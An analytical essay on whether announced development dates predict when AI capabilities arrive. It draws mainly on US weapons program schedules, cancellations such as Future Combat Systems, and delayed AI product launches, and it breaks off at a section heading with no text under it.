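# Are Announced Development Schedules Reliable Evidence for AI Capability Timelines?

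## What does an announced date claim, and what counts as arrival?

An announced schedule is a public statement, by the organization that builds or pays for a technology, that a capability will be ready by a given date. Defense ministries issue such dates for weapons, car makers for self-driving software, and AI laboratories for systems that can do research. People who forecast AI progress often treat these dates as evidence, reasonably, because developers know their own projects better than outsiders do. The strength of that evidence depends on how often past dates have been met. This is hard to count because speakers commit to very different things when they name a date, and because one project can pass several milestones that could each count as arrival.

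Here, a capability is what a system can do under stated conditions, whether or not anyone outside the developer can use it. Deployment means releasing the system to its intended users, which can come years later.

### Five kinds of date

The most formal dates appear in contracts, where payment may depend on them, and in the official baselines of government programs. Under the U.S. Code, the head of each US military department must write a baseline covering cost, schedule and performance for every major weapons program before development starts, again before production, and again before full-rate production. Once a program has entered development, officials cannot commit money to it without an approved baseline unless a senior Pentagon official specifically allows it. Program managers must report deviations from the baseline. Elsewhere in the Code, Congress defined a "significant change to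 the schedule" as any delay of more than six months in a reported event. A missed milestone therefore leads mainly to a report explaining the delay.

Officials can also replace the schedule with a new one and count delay from the new dates, which they call rebaselining. *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, a Congressional Research Service guide to the law on weapons cost overruns, describes how Congress dealt with the same trick in cost figures. The defense act for fiscal 2006 made the original estimate a yardstick for cost growth, so the Pentagon could not escape a breach simply by writing a new baseline. That safeguard applies to costs, so anyone reading a figure for delay still has to check which baseline it starts from.

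Goals that politicians set are looser, partly because the person who names the date seldom does the work. The White House (2025) issued an order, dated 24 November 2025, on the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy effort to build a shared AI platform for science. The energy secretary was to "seek to demonstrate" an initial operating capability within 270 days, by 21 August 2026. Read literally, the order commits the department only to an attempt, and even that is subject to available appropriations.

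Companies sometimes publish their internal targets. In October 2025, OpenAI announced a goal of having an automated "research intern" by the following September, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "plausible", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. A company puts its reputation at stake by publishing such a target, but American securities law gives it considerable protection if it misses. Congress has created a safe harbor from shareholder suits for forward-looking statements. Investors once sued Tesla over its goal of building 5,000 cars a week by the end of 2017, alleging that the company knew it would fail. A federal appeals court found the goal to be "unquestionably a forward-looking statement", according to Simpson Thacher's *Ninth Circuit Projected Timelines Concerning a New Product Are Forward-Looking Statements*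 (2021).

A product launch date is a promise to customers, who may buy something because of it. In June 2024 Apple presented a more capable Siri, its voice assistant, among other AI features for the iPhone, and wrote that some features would come "over the course of the next year" (Apple, 2024). In March 2025 it told Axios that the work would take "longer than we thought" (*Apple confirms delay for AI-enhanced Siri*, 2025). Customers sued for false advertising. Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle (Gioino, *Apple promised a smarter Siri, but a lawsuit says it didn’t deliver*, 2026), and a judge gave the deal preliminary approval in July 2026 (Tsai, *Delayed Siri Features Settlement*, 2026).

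An executive's personal prediction commits the speaker to the least. In 2024 a federal court threw out an investors' suit over statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, about the company's driver-assistance systems. The judge found most of the statements to be forward-looking, too general to sue over, or not false at the time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024). Tesla's lawyers had argued that several of the statements about timelines and safety were "corporate puffery", which in law means optimism so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it, and the judge agreed, according to Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles. Forecasters might rely less on those timelines, given that the company itself made this argument.

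### Which arrival?

Even a firm date settles nothing until someone says what has to happen by then. The possible events usually come in a rough order:

- a laboratory demonstration, in which the system does the task under conditions that the developer chooses;
- internal use, when the developer's own staff rely on it;
- limited release to selected outsiders;
- general release, when any eligible customer can have it;
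- wide use, when most of the people it was meant for have taken it up.

The military counterpart of general release is initial operational capability (IOC), the point at which a system is available in its minimum usefully deployable form. *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a Defense Acquisition University guide, defines IOC as the point when some of the units due to receive a system have it and can use and maintain it. Full operational capability comes when all of those units have the system and can do both. Officials write the exact test into each program's requirements document, so reaching IOC can require quite different things in different programs.

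An invented example shows how much the choice matters. In January 2020, a company announces that its truck-unloading robot will be ready by January 2023. The following events then occur.

| Event | Date | Against the announced date |
|---|---|---|
| The robot unloads a truck in the company's laboratory | July 2021 | 18 months early |
| The company uses it daily in its own depot | October 2022 | 3 months early |
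| Five chosen customers try it | September 2023 | 8 months late |
| Any customer can buy it | January 2025 | 2 years late |
| Most large depots use it | January 2028 | 5 years late |

The company can truthfully report that it finished early, even though a depot manager who planned around 2023 can rightly complain of two lost years. The rows near the top of the table matter for forecasts of what machines can do, and those near the bottom matter for forecasts about warehouse jobs.

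The Genesis Mission's goal was ambiguous in this way. On 22 July 2026, a month before the deadline, the Department of Energy showed a pre-recorded video of the platform at a conference in Washington, after what FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) describes as several delays and false starts. The department also named 278 teams that would get access later. The department was early if the goal was a demonstration, but the video did not meet the goal if it was a platform those teams could work on. The order combined the two ideas by asking officials to "demonstrate" an "operating capability", so people could disagree about whether the department had met the August deadline.

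Such arguments are hardest to resolve when a milestone is self-graded, meaning that the organization that announced it also defines it, measures it and decides whether it has been met. The research intern is an example, since OpenAI itself declared in *Research acceleration* (2026) that the goal had been reached "according to our measurements". OpenAI may well be right, but outsiders can't check the intern the way anyone with a suitable iPhone can check whether the new Siri has come out. A success of this kind is therefore weaker evidence that the company's dates are reliable. Some milestones are only partly self-graded. A weapons program's sponsors also define their own IOC, but they do it in writing and in advance, and outside auditors read the result.

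### Measuring lateness

Six months is a bad slip on a one-year project and a trivial one on a fifteen-year project. To compare them, divide the time a project took by the time its developer said it would take:

schedule ratio = actual duration ÷ planned duration

A ratio of 1 means the release was on time, and 2 means it took twice as long as planned. For Siri, Apple's "over the course of the next year" can be read as a plan of 12 months from 10 June 2024. This reading is generous in one respect, since Apple did not say which features it meant. Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) reports that Apple eventually set general release for 14 September 2026. That is a little over 27 months after the announcement, a ratio of about 2.3 (27 ÷ 12).

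The ratio depends on which start and end dates are used. Software developers could test the new Siri from 8 June 2026, according to MacRumors' *Apple Announces When iOS 27 and Revamped 'Siri AI' Will Be Released* (2026), which makes the ratio 2.0 for limited release. The count could also start at the delay notice of March 2025, when Apple promised the features "in the coming year". If that meant 12 months, Apple took 18, and the ratio falls from 2.3 to 1.5 only because the baseline changed.

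The ratio also has a weakness with short plans. A company that promises a product in two weeks and ships it in four scores 2, the same as a program planned for ten years that takes twenty, so averaging the two scores makes little sense.

A worse problem with averages is that they leave out unfinished projects, which have no actual duration yet. Suppose ten projects each have a four-year plan. After five years, four have finished, in an average of 4.5 years, so their average ratio of actual to planned duration is 1.1. The other six are missing from that average because they are late, all by at least a year. Now suppose three of the six finish after eight years and the sponsors cancel the last three. The average ratio for the seven finished projects rises to 1.5. The average still omits the cancelled projects, and no number would represent them properly, because they never delivered the capability.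 If we rank all ten from fastest to slowest, with "never" at the end, the middle of the list is eight years, a ratio of 2.

Statisticians call the unfinished cases censored, and the standard remedy is to record each one as having taken "at least this long" instead of leaving it out. The developer's current estimate is a poor substitute. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, encountered this problem with weapons programs. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) put their average time to deliver a capability at over 12 years. Several programs had pushed back their interim milestones without moving the delivery date, or had set no new delivery date, so GAO concluded that the average would probably rise.

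### Bias, noise and what else an announcement carries

Announced dates can still be useful for forecasting when developers miss them. Suppose a developer's announced durations are always 30 percent too short, so it announces 7 months and takes 10, then announces 14 and takes 20. Every date is wrong, but a forecaster who knows the pattern can divide each announced duration by 0.7 and get the correct one. This kind of error is bias, and correcting for it recovers all the information in the date.

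Noise is harder to correct. Another developer might announce 12, 24 and 36 months for three projects that then take 40, 30 and 40. The longer announcements do not go with longer projects, so no constant multiplier can turn them into useful forecasts. Even the best multiplier chosen in hindsight (anything from about 1.11 to 1.25) leaves an average miss of 10 months. Ignoring the announcements and guessing 37 months for each project, roughly the average actual duration, leaves an average miss of a little over 4 months.

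Real records mix the two, so a forecaster needs to know how widely past ratios vary as well as their average. When a developer's ratios average 1.5, the announced date is almost as useful as a correct one if nearly all of them lie between 1.4 and 1.6. If they range from 0.8 to 5, the corrected date is not much better than a guess. A forecaster needs a model to turn that scatter into a probability, and even the best model requires a record that uses one definition of arrival throughout.

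Besides predicting a date, an announcement can be a sign that the developer has committed resources and a hint that it has private knowledge. Either can inform a forecast even when the date itself is worthless.

An announced schedule can be evidence about resources. OpenAI gave its research dates alongside a plan for $1.4 trillion of computing infrastructure, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025). A reader who dismissed the dates could still conclude that a great deal of money was heading toward the goal, which makes it more likely that someone eventually reaches it, though the planned spending may not happen. An approved weapons baseline is firmer evidence about resources, because officials need one before they can commit most development money.

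Developers see test results that outsiders do not, and it is harder to tell how far an announcement reflects them. In March 2025 an Apple manager told staff that the new Siri features worked properly only two-thirds to 80 percent of the time, according to a leaked account quoted in Willison's blog post *Apple's Siri Chief Calls AI Delays Ugly and Embarrassing, Promises Fixes* (2025). The public's first solid hint of this was Apple's announcement of the delay. A precise date can also be a hint, because a company that can name the day has probably seen the product work. In June 2026 Apple would say only that the release was coming in the "fall", and it named the day at its autumn iPhone event. How much to read into such a hint depends on what a wrong date would cost the speaker. Apple had just agreed to pay $250 million over one, whereas an executive speculating about the future may pay nothing.

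## How late do weapons programs deliver?

The fullest record of announced dates comes from US weapons programs. For decades the Department of Defense has regularly reported to Congress the planned date of initial operational capability (IOC) for each of its largest programs, and later the actual date. Several groups of analysts have compared the two. Programs that delivered took, on average, about a third longer than the earliest plan on file. This average understates the delays because it leaves out programs that never delivered and measures some delays from plans that officials had already revised.

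### Twelve years from start to delivery

The latest official figures come from the GAO assessment of July 2026, which covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive programs. Of these, 75 are major defense acquisition programs, a legal category that generally covers programs expected to cost more than $1 billion to develop or $4.5 billion to procure. Forty-three of the 75 had reached initial operational capability (IOC), after an average of 132 months, or 11 years. Another 17 had not reached it yet and expected to take an average of 149 months, a little over 12 years. The remaining 15 had no reported date or a classified one.

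These numbers are total times from the start of a program, and readers can easily mistake them for delays. A program that was planned to take ten years and takes twelve is two years behind schedule. The web address of an Army Times article on the assessment contains the words "12 years behind schedule", although the article quotes GAO correctly. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to 'struggle' with key weapons development timelines* gives the 12 years as a total. It also reports that the Navy should bring the newest version of its Arleigh Burke destroyer to IOC by the end of fiscal 2027, roughly three years after the original date.

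The two averages don't show that programs are getting slower, either. The 132-month average records actual delivery times, while the 149-month average is a forecast by the people running the programs. Slow programs are also overrepresented in the unfinished group at any given moment, because a program that takes 20 years to deliver stays unfinished four times as long as one that takes five.

### Official dates that stay fixed

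GAO expects the 12-year figure to rise because it doubts the dates behind it. Before a weapon reaches IOC, engineers normally finish development tests, military crews then try the weapon in realistic conditions, and officials approve production. If one step slips by a year and the IOC date doesn't change, there is a year less for the remaining steps.

In 2025 GAO reported that six programs had delayed initial operational capability (IOC) by more than a year. In 2026 it found only two with an official delay of about that size, but eight more had postponed steps leading up to IOC, such as operational testing or the decision on full-rate production. Another six were working out new IOC dates and did not yet have them.

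Official dates can be slow to reflect delays, as with the Columbia-class submarine. The Navy has moved the submarine's initial operational capability (IOC) date by six months, but the program estimates that the first boat will be delivered at least 18 months later than contracted.

The Air Force's new nuclear cruise missile, the Long Range Standoff weapon, has officially slipped by four months, largely because the old aircraft that support its tests were often not ready to fly. Officials say they are still committed to reaching initial operational capability by November 2030. At the time of GAO's review, the program had completed nine test flights in roughly the first 15 months of testing and had about 20 months to complete 27 more before operational testing starts in September 2027. To do so, it must fly tests at more than twice the earlier rate, with little room for a failure.

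A March 2024 design review of the Army's Future Long Range Assault Aircraft found that the schedule was at high risk and that production could start up to 18 months late. Army leaders then decided to start production 18 months earlier than planned. Program officials have not yet worked out a schedule that fits that decision.

In all these cases, a forecaster who watched the tests would learn about trouble before one who watched the official date. But some delays have little to do with the work. The Army pushed back the end of the first stage of HADES, a surveillance jet, by about three months. Officials said no extra work was needed and that they moved the date to use the full five years the rules allow.

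### Planned and actual time

GAO's averages show how long programs take, but measuring lateness also requires the original schedule. The largest comparison of planned and actual schedules is *Understanding Acquisition Speed for the Defense Department's Costliest and Most Complex Programs* (Dwyer, 2020), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It covers more than 200 programs and subprograms going back to the early 1960s. For each, Dwyer recorded the cycle time (the time from program start to IOC) and the cycle time growth (the percentage by which the actual cycle time exceeded the first estimate).

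The mean cycle time was 6.9 years and the median was 6.6. Mean growth in cycle time was 31.3 percent, but median growth was only 15.4 percent, so the typical program was modestly late and a minority of very late ones pulled the average up. These growth figures correspond to schedule ratios of about 1.31 and 1.15. A program with a six-year plan would take 7.9 years at the mean growth rate and 6.9 at the median.

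Among programs that had reached IOC, Dwyer found no trend over time in either measure. Programs from the 1970s were about as slow and about as late as those from the 2000s, despite repeated attempts at reform. Old cases are therefore still somewhat useful for judging new ones.

In *Updates to Selected Analyses from the Performance of the Defense Acquisition System*, Pentagon officials Hastings, Houston and Joseph (2019) looked at 93 programs and subprograms that had reached IOC. They compared those that started with full development to those that started at a later stage, when initial production was approved. Programs in the second group are often upgrades of something that already works.

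| Starting point | Programs | Mean plan (years) | Mean actual (years) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full development | 70 | 5.7 | 7.7 | 36% |
| Initial production | 23 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 16% |
| All | 93 | 5.1 | 6.8 | 33% |

The actual times also varied much more than the planned times. The longest plan was 12.2 years, but the slowest program, the V-22 Osprey tiltrotor aircraft, took 21.2 years. Planners seem to have had some idea which projects would be long, but much less idea how long the slowest ones would take.

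Schedule growth depends on a program's planned duration as well as its actual duration. Hastings and colleagues found much more growth than the department had reported in 2016, even though the median actual cycle time had fallen from 7.6 years to 6.8. They attribute this to more aggressive plans. A forecaster who saw only the growth percentages would have concluded that the Pentagon was getting slower.

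They also found that, among programs that started with full development, recent ones had less growth than older ones. This is weaker evidence of progress than it looks, because the data include only programs that finished by 2018. A program that began in 2012 could be among the 93 only if it finished in about six years, so any program from that year that ran very late is missing.

### Why the totals differ, and why they flatter

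GAO's 11 years and Dwyer's 6.9 can both be right because they cover different programs and count from different starting points. Dwyer counts from the approval of full development or of initial production, even where she had an earlier date. GAO usually counts from full development too, but for a few programs it counts from an earlier technology phase, and for programs that began on a fast-track process it counts from the start of that effort. For example, the Air Force began a fast-track effort to put new engines on its B-52 bombers, then moved the program to the standard process, where it expects to need another seven years to reach initial capability. Counted from the start of the fast-track effort, the total is 14 years.

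GAO covers the programs on the Pentagon's current list, while Dwyer covers half a century of programs and, where she can, counts later versions of a weapon separately. A new version of an existing missile may need only a few years of work, so counting it separately lowers the average.

Dwyer's figures for lateness are probably too low, partly because she excluded cancelled programs, whose data looked unreliable. She accepts that this may make the record look better than it was. The exclusion could leave out many programs. Of the 242 programs and subprograms that Hastings and colleagues began with, 41 had been cancelled or reorganized before reaching initial operational capability (IOC).

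Rebaselining hides more of the delay, because the revised schedule replaces the original in the reports to Congress. Dwyer used the earliest report she could find for each program, but some of those reports may have come out after a revision. She couldn't easily tell which, so she kept them all. To guard against this problem, Hastings and colleagues dropped 52 programs whose earliest baseline was set more than two years after the program started, which made the comparison cleaner but the sample smaller.

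Congress has sometimes approved such resets. The same defense act for fiscal 2006 that tied cost overruns to the original estimate also let 25 programs replace their original baselines with their current ones. They included the V-22, the F-22 fighter and the Army's Future Combat Systems. Congress did this to spare them from declaring a critical cost breach.

Dwyer's sample also includes some unfinished programs that had started at least five years earlier. For these she used the current official estimate of IOC, the kind of date that GAO found unchanged while tests slipped. Where the estimate made at the start of development was missing, she used the one made at the start of production, when managers knew more and had less time left to forecast. Both choices make 31 percent a low estimate of average lateness, though these data don't show how low.

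### Is the plan still informative?

If plans were always a third too short, they would be easy to correct. It would be more worrying if plans had no connection with results, or if the most optimistic plans always missed by the most. Dwyer tested the second possibility with a measure that David Tate of the Institute for Defense Analyses proposed. It defines a schedule's optimism as the percentage by which it is shorter than the average time for past systems of the same type. Past aircraft took 6.6 years on average, so a plan to build a new one in 5.9 years is about 10 percent optimistic.

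She then fitted an equation to the data. With growth and optimism written as fractions (0.10 for 10 percent), and ln standing for the natural logarithm, it is:

ln(1 + growth) = 0.220 + 0.123 × ln(1 + optimism)

The equation gives quite different numbers from Dwyer's summary of the result, which is that a program can expect about 26 percent growth for every ten percent of optimism. That summary makes it sound as if a plan that was 20 percent optimistic would run 52 percent late. The table below applies the equation to plans for a new aircraft.

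| Planned time (years) | Optimism | Predicted growth | Predicted actual time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6 | 0% | 25% | 8.2 |
| 5.9 | 10% | 26% | 7.5 |
| 5.3 | 20% | 27% | 6.7 |
| 3.3 | 50% | 31% | 4.3 |

Nearly all of the 26 percent would remain at zero optimism, because it comes from the equation's constant, 0.220, which applies to every program whatever its plan. Ten percent optimism adds only about one and a half percentage points. The adjusted R-squared is 0.03, meaning that optimism accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in growth. When Dwyer added other factors to the model, including system type and oversight style, the effect of 10 percent optimism fell to about one percentage point.

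Drezner and Smith (1990) reached a similar result in *An Analysis of Weapon System Acquisition Schedules*, a report for the research organization RAND. They found no strong association among a program's planned length, the factors that shaped the plan and the actual schedule outcome. They took this to suggest that programs with fairly short schedules can sometimes meet them.

Despite these overruns, a program's planned length is some evidence of how long it will take. If programs overrun by about the same percentage whether their plans are bold or cautious, those with shorter plans tend to finish sooner, as the last column of the table shows. The Pentagon's own averages fit this pattern. The group that planned on 3.3 years took 3.8, and the group that planned on 5.7 took 7.7. Some of this agreement is artificial, because plans that officials revised partway through will be closer to the result.

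Plans are of very little help in predicting which programs will be very late. Optimism explains about 3 percent of the variation in growth, and a forecaster who adds a quarter or a third to every plan will still be very inaccurate in many individual cases.

### Immature technology

Other features of a program predict delay better. In one of Dwyer's models, satellites had about 35 percent more schedule growth than aircraft. She says satellites take long to develop partly because engineers can rarely upgrade them after launch and so have to get them right beforehand. Programs that began when the Pentagon's central office had loosened its control over the military services averaged about 16 percentage points more schedule growth than those that began under tight control, although the difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

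GAO puts the most weight on whether the technology works before the program starts. It measures this with technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale from basic principles observed (1) to a system proven in use (9). A technology counts as mature at level 7, when a prototype has worked in realistic conditions. For satellites, GAO accepts level 6, because testing in realistic conditions would mean testing in space.

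The clearest evidence comes from the middle tier of acquisition, a fast-track process that the Pentagon uses to prototype or field weapons within five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programs that GAO examined entered it with immature technologies. Some were at level 3 or 4, meaning the technology had at most worked in a laboratory. According to GAO, moving up even one level can take several years, and the higher levels are harder to reach. A program that starts at level 4 must move up three levels before its technology is mature, and the five years must also cover the rest of its work. Of eight programs still on the fast track, seven had technologies that needed further development.

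Since 2018, eleven programs have started without listing their critical technologies, which are the new technologies the system depends on. The Army did this with its XM30 combat vehicle. It listed them seven years after putting the program on the fast track, and then found that several were immature.

Shelby Oakley, a director at GAO, told Defense News that programs increasingly use the fast track to develop technology, even though its purpose is to produce something troops can use. "This is why we are not seeing capabilities fielded any faster," she said. Under Pentagon policy, the fast track is not for programs that mainly develop technology, but programs do not need mature technology to start. In 2026 the Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendation to require mature technology at the start or have programs develop the immature parts separately.

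The Air Force's Hypersonic Attack Cruise Missile is nearing the end of its five years. GAO lists it among the programs with immature technology that are at least a year late in moving to their next stage. According to Breaking Defense, the Air Force cut the planned test flights from seven to five, and even after that officials told GAO that they had "effectively zero margin left". One serious failure would probably stop them from finishing the tests in time.

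GAO's example of the opposite is the F-15EX fighter, whose critical technologies were all at level 7 or higher when it joined the fast track. It moved to full-rate production within five years. This is only one aircraft, and it updates a fighter the Air Force has flown since the 1970s, so it was probably an easier project in other ways too.

Larger samples partly support this. In the Pentagon's figures, programs that started at initial production, with most of their development behind them, had less than half the schedule growth of the others. Dwyer found that such programs were significantly faster, but the difference in schedule growth was not statistically significant in her data. Mature technology clearly makes programs shorter, but the evidence that it also keeps them on schedule is weaker.

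A forecaster who relies on readiness levels should also check who assigned them. The managers of an Army short-range air defense missile made their own assessment and found some critical technologies less mature than the contractors, Raytheon and Lockheed Martin, had reported. The managers were not certain why, but suggested the contractors might be using a looser definition.

### IOC without the capability

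Like the studies, this section has so far counted a weapon as delivered when officials declare IOC. That works only if the weapon can do its job by then, and some can't.

The Air Force declared IOC for its KC-46A refueling tanker in October 2024. By January 2026 Boeing had delivered 101 aircraft but still had not completed the set of equipment the program required (18 aircraft, nine sets of wing refueling pods and two spare engines), partly because of problems with certifying and producing the pods. The redesign of the camera system used to steer the refueling boom had also just slipped by another year. The original system gives such poor depth perception that an operator could scratch a stealth aircraft with the boom. The Air Force argues that accepting tankers while fixing them is the quickest way to full capability, and it may be right. But the choice of milestone changes when a forecast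 about the program would resolve. A forecast based on the IOC declaration would have resolved in 2024, while one based on delivery of the required equipment would still have been open in January 2026. Even the careful dataset by Hastings and colleagues mixes the two milestones, because it uses IOC where possible and delivery of the required equipment otherwise.

A system can also be usable before it is officially declared fully operational. The Space Force has postponed full operational capability for its first new weather satellite by a year, to September 2026, because other organizations' ground systems were not ready. Officials say the satellite is already supplying usable data.

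Counting deliveries can also mislead, because equipment may be delivered before it is ready for use. The Army has spent eight years and three separate efforts on an augmented-reality headset for soldiers. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), the program has produced headsets but has not yet delivered an operational capability.

Managers can also change what a milestone means. The Air Force had planned the first flight of Sentinel, its new intercontinental missile, from an underground silo in March 2028. It now plans to launch the first five test missiles from a pad above ground, beginning in 2027, and the first silo launch has moved to the spring or early summer of 2030. Starting with pad launches makes engineering sense because early flights with fewer requirements let the team learn sooner. But anyone who tracks only the date of the "first flight" will think the program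 is ahead of schedule, even though the first silo launch has slipped by about two years.

The most extreme case is the Navy's Hypersonic Air-Launched Offensive Anti-Surface Warfare program, which was meant to produce a hypersonic anti-ship missile launched from aircraft. GAO records that the program completed its fast-track effort earlier than planned without delivering any capability, and elsewhere lists the program as cancelled. Judged by its end date alone, the effort would have a schedule ratio below 1, better than most of the programs in this section.

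## How often does the promised capability never come?

Average delays include only programs that delivered something, and a fair number never do. The most useful count comes from the Pentagon study by Hastings and colleagues. Officials cancelled or reorganized 41 of the 242 programs on the study's starting list (17 percent) before they reached initial operational capability (IOC).

The risk for a new program is probably higher. Some of the 242 were presumably still in development and could be canceled later, so it makes more sense to count only programs with known outcomes. The study's final sample contains 93 programs that reached IOC. Adding the 41 failures gives 134 programs, of which 31 percent failed. That is too high, because Hastings and colleagues dropped 52 programs with late baselines, many of which may have delivered. If all 52 did, the failure rate falls to 22 percent. Some of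 the reorganized programs may also have delivered under another name. A forecaster who wants a single starting figure could reasonably use one in five.

The count gives every program equal weight, so an improved missile counts as much as Future Combat Systems (FCS), which the Army intended for about a third of its active force. FCS never reached IOC, and its history shows how an announced date can move for years before officials give up on it.

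### The dates of Future Combat Systems

The Army's Future Combat Systems program was meant to replace tanks and other heavy fighting vehicles with a lighter family of crewed vehicles, robots, drones and sensors, all linked by a wireless network. Better information was supposed to make up for thinner armor. After the program failed, the Army commissioned RAND to write a history of the program. *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2012) records how its schedule changed.

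Army planners originally expected technologies of this kind around 2020. In February 2000 the Army agreed with DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, to spend six years on concepts and technology before full development began in fiscal 2006. Their request to industry set a 2012 delivery target. The Congressional Research Service's *Army Future Combat System (FCS) “Spin-Outs” and Ground Combat Vehicle (GCV)* gives 2011 as the reported date for the first operational unit and 2032 for converting the whole force.

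In September 2001, Army leaders moved the schedule up by three years, cutting them from the early stage when engineers were supposed to find out whether the technologies worked. Development would start in 2003, the first unit would get its equipment in 2008, and initial operational capability would come in 2010. General Eric Shinseki, then the Army's chief of staff, wanted a unit in the field by the end of the decade. Officials and contractors told RAND that they had felt strong pressure to meet that date, and many of them believed they could.

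The Pentagon approved the start of development in May 2003. The table shows the official IOC date then and after each of two restructurings.

| Official plan | IOC date | Months from May 2003 | Ratio to first plan | Months left when set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2003 baseline | December 2010 | 91 | 1.00 | 91 |
| November 2005 baseline | December 2014 | 139 | 1.53 | 109 |
| December 2007 report | August 2015 | 147 | 1.62 | 92 |

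FCS was never completed, so these ratios compare a later plan with the first one. The last column shows that at the end of 2007, after four and a half years of development, planned IOC was as far away as it had been at the start.

The program did complete one big step, a preliminary design review covering all the systems together. The Army had scheduled it for December 2004, 19 months into development, but held it in May 2009, after 72 months, for an actual schedule ratio of 3.8.

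The final date slipped proportionally much less than the early steps because of how the Army revised the schedule. The 2003 plan allowed 72 months between the design review and IOC, and the 2005 and 2007 plans allowed 76. So the Army moved the final date back by the months already lost and assumed that the remaining work would take almost exactly as long as first planned, though nothing in the record up to then supported that assumption. A forecaster in 2007 would have done better to rely on the early steps, which were running at several times their planned length, than on the final date, which implied an overrun of 62 percent.

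The Pentagon cancelled FCS in June 2009, 18 months before the original date of December 2010, so the program never missed that date in the ordinary sense. A track record that includes only dates that came due while a program was still running would leave out FCS.

### What was visible in 2003

DARPA's director and GAO both raised doubts about the schedule before development began. In 2000, the director, Frank Fernandez, publicly called the program high-risk and its schedule aggressive, and said he expected technical trouble. As RAND recounts, GAO warned that the Army planned to develop a network and many systems at once "in less time than DOD typically needs to develop a single advanced system". GAO suggested breaking the program into smaller pieces, allowing more time, or demonstrating more of the technology first, but the Army kept the date.

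The technology was also known to be immature. *Defense Acquisitions* (Francis, 2009), GAO testimony to a Senate subcommittee, reports that 40 percent of the critical technologies were nearing maturity in 2003, though Pentagon policy called for all of them to be mature by then. Army officials thought they could bring the rest up to standard in three years, but in 2009, six years later, they were still running evaluations to show that several technologies met even the minimum level.

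That minimum was lenient. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2010), a later report on what should follow FCS, says the Army was aiming for technology readiness level 6, a prototype tested in a relevant environment, which is one level below what GAO counts as mature.

The job grew as engineers learned more about it. In 2003 the Army expected to need 33 million lines of software, already the most of any program in the Pentagon's history. According to Francis, the estimate had risen to more than 114 million by 2009. The Army had designed the whole force around flying the crewed vehicles in C-130 transport planes, but it had to abandon that plan when their weight grew from 19 tons to 29. FCS also depended on new radios and a communications network from two separate programs, both of which ran late.

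By 2009 the Army had used about 60 percent of its planned development time and money and had reached only the preliminary design stage. The hardest and most expensive work usually comes after that.

The same overhaul of the Army also produced the Stryker, an interim vehicle based on an existing Canadian design and meant for use until FCS was ready. The Army signed the contract in November 2000, equipped the first brigade in 2002, and sent a brigade to Iraq in late 2003. The same leaders set both schedules under the same time pressure, but only the Stryker started from something that already worked. It was also a far smaller project, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from mature technology alone.

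### Money, need or technology?

The reason for a cancellation matters a lot to someone forecasting when a technology will be possible. If engineers could not make the system work, the technology is probably further off than the plan implied. If the money ran out or the sponsor stopped wanting the system, the forecaster learns only that it had not arrived by the time it was cancelled. The reason matters less for forecasting when troops will have the equipment, because they go without it in either case.

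In January 2007 the Army's acquisition chief, Claude Bolton, wrote that the cuts in the second restructuring were "strictly budget driven" and did not reflect poor work by the contractors. This was partly true, since the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan were competing for the same funds and Congress had trimmed the FCS budget for several years in a row. But the cuts he described can explain at most the last 8 months of the 56-month slip in the IOC date, because the other 48 were already in the 2005 baseline.

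Added work also partly explains the earlier slip. The Army had dropped four of the 18 planned systems in 2003 to save money, but it restored them in the first restructuring and also promised to give some FCS equipment to units already at war. The ratio of 1.53 therefore reflects both delay and added work. Yet when the Army cut the program back to 14 systems in 2007, the date moved eight months later instead of returning toward 2010. Tighter budgets explain some of that further delay, but the added systems were probably not the main cause of the original slip.

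Defense Secretary Robert Gates gave further reasons when he announced the end of FCS in April 2009. He said questions about the vehicle design remained unanswered, and he disliked the contractors' fee terms. He also thought that light vehicles relying on information for protection did not suit the close-quarters fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, and that the program had no role for the mine-resistant trucks on which the Pentagon had just spent $25 billion. RAND does not list lateness among the reasons in his speech.

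The technical record is at least as damaging to FCS as the change in the Army's needs, although someone who read only Gates's speech might classify the program as a case of changed need. An Army task force later supported Gates about the change, concluding that trading heavy armor for better information was a poor choice for the way the Army now had to fight. But Francis concluded that the Army could not have carried out the program within reasonable limits of engineering, time or money. After six years and an estimated $18 billion (RAND puts the spending nearer $14 billion), nobody knew whether the concept would work.

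FCS is best treated as a failure of both kinds, and the two are connected. A seven-and-a-half-year plan leaves plenty of time for a war to change what an army wants, and each delay adds more. Slow technical progress raises the chance that a program will end for a reason that sounds unrelated to technology, so forecasters should not dismiss a cancellation as uninformative just because the official explanation mentions only budgets or strategy.

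### What survived

Some parts of FCS outlived it. The Army ended work on the crewed vehicles but kept a smaller package for its infantry brigades:

- a small ground robot;
- a small drone;
- two kinds of unattended ground sensor;
- a missile launcher for hitting targets out of sight;
- a kit of radios and computers to connect them.

According to GAO, the Pentagon approved limited production of this package in December 2009 even though it had acknowledged that the equipment was immature, unreliable and not performing as required. The Army planned to field it in fiscal 2011 and 2012, and to extend the surviving FCS technologies to all 73 of its combat brigades by 2025. The Congressional Research Service asked at the time whether such a long plan could survive, given the cancellation of the Army's Crusader howitzer and Comanche helicopter. By 2012, RAND reported that the Army had cancelled most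 of the systems it had tried to carry over.

The Army also announced a new deadline of 2017 for fielding the first Ground Combat Vehicle, an infantry carrier, and said it would use only mature technology this time. In 2026 it was still developing an infantry combat vehicle, the XM30.

Some parts of FCS survived its cancellation, which makes it harder to judge when the technology was possible. A forecast that the Army would field a networked brigade of light vehicles by 2010 failed completely. A forecast about small military robots, which were also part of FCS, would need its own evidence, because the cancellation of a large program is weak evidence about each component. FCS bundled 18 systems, and the brigade could not be ready until the slowest essential part was.

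### Three recent cancellations

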